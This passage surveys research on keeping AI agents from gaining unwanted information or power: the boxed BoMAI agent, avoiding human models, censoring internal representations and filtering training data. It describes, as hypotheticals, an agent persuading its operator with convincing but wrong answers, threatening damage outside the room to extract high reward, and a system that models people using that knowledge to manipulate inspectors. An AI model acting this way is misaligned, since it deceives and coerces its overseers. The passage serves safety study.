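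An agent that stays within its limits may still waste resources. A price suits that problem better, since all the information is permitted and the only question is whether it is worth having.

### Removing the reason to learn

Prices and limits leave the information useful to the agent. A third approach is to design the agent's situation so that the information would not help it. This means closing every path between the information and the agent's reward in the causal diagrams described earlier.

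Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a related idea to power over the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text for the operator, who types a reply and gives it a reward. Its work is divided into episodes, and it tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero, so by the time the agent could affect anything outside, it can earn no more reward in that episode.

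The agent might still believe something false about its situation, for example that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which someone outside could change later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They prove that the agent eventually settles for good on a model in which outside events can't affect its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as this preference becomes stronger. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

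The safety proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous belief needs more memory than the true one. The evidence is indirect. Among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The proof concerns the long run, and the paper offers only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before then. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also bases its result on a formal assumption, which it examines empirically.

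BoMAI has no incentive to seek power outside the room, but it still has a reason to gather information. It hands control to the human mentor for a whole episode with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn. This exploration dies away even without a penalty on gathering information, because the agent starts with finite uncertainty.

BoMAI also has reason to learn what the operator finds persuasive. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is rewarded for convincing answers, and for correct ones only as far as the operator can recognise them. They think deception inside the room would be safe enough for people to correct by trial and error. They are more concerned that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, but they argue that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

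### Keeping information about people from a system

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who work on AI safety, argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* for more research on systems that don't model people at all. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network. A design that looks good to a human inspector probably is good if the AI knows nothing about human judgment, but it may only look good if the AI has learned what inspectors approve of. A system that understands people well is also better able to manipulate them, and a fault could cause it to use that knowledge against them.

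One way to keep such knowledge out is to erase it during training. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, an idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would train a second network to extract forbidden knowledge from the main network's internal activity, and train the main network to prevent this. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that this requires a precise definition of what is forbidden. The method also resembles a price in that it would make outside knowledge less attractive to learn without ruling it out. Participants in another exchange acknowledged this limit, and that a very capable system might therefore learn it anyway.

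Designers can also leave the knowledge out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But models can sometimes reconstruct what is missing. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it.

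Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks some information about people will inevitably leak, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he objects to making safety depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He prefers methods that would still work if the AI understood people well. These are arguments about future systems, and no experiment has settled them.

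Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models has serious drawbacks. A transport network is for people, so even describing the task reveals something about where they live and how they travel. People also leave out much of what they want when they give instructions, and a system that knows nothing about people can't fill in the gaps. Such a system might still prove theorems or design materials, but somebody would have to work out how to turn its results into something people value. A banking assistant can't avoid information about people, because it has to read a customer's records to check a balance.
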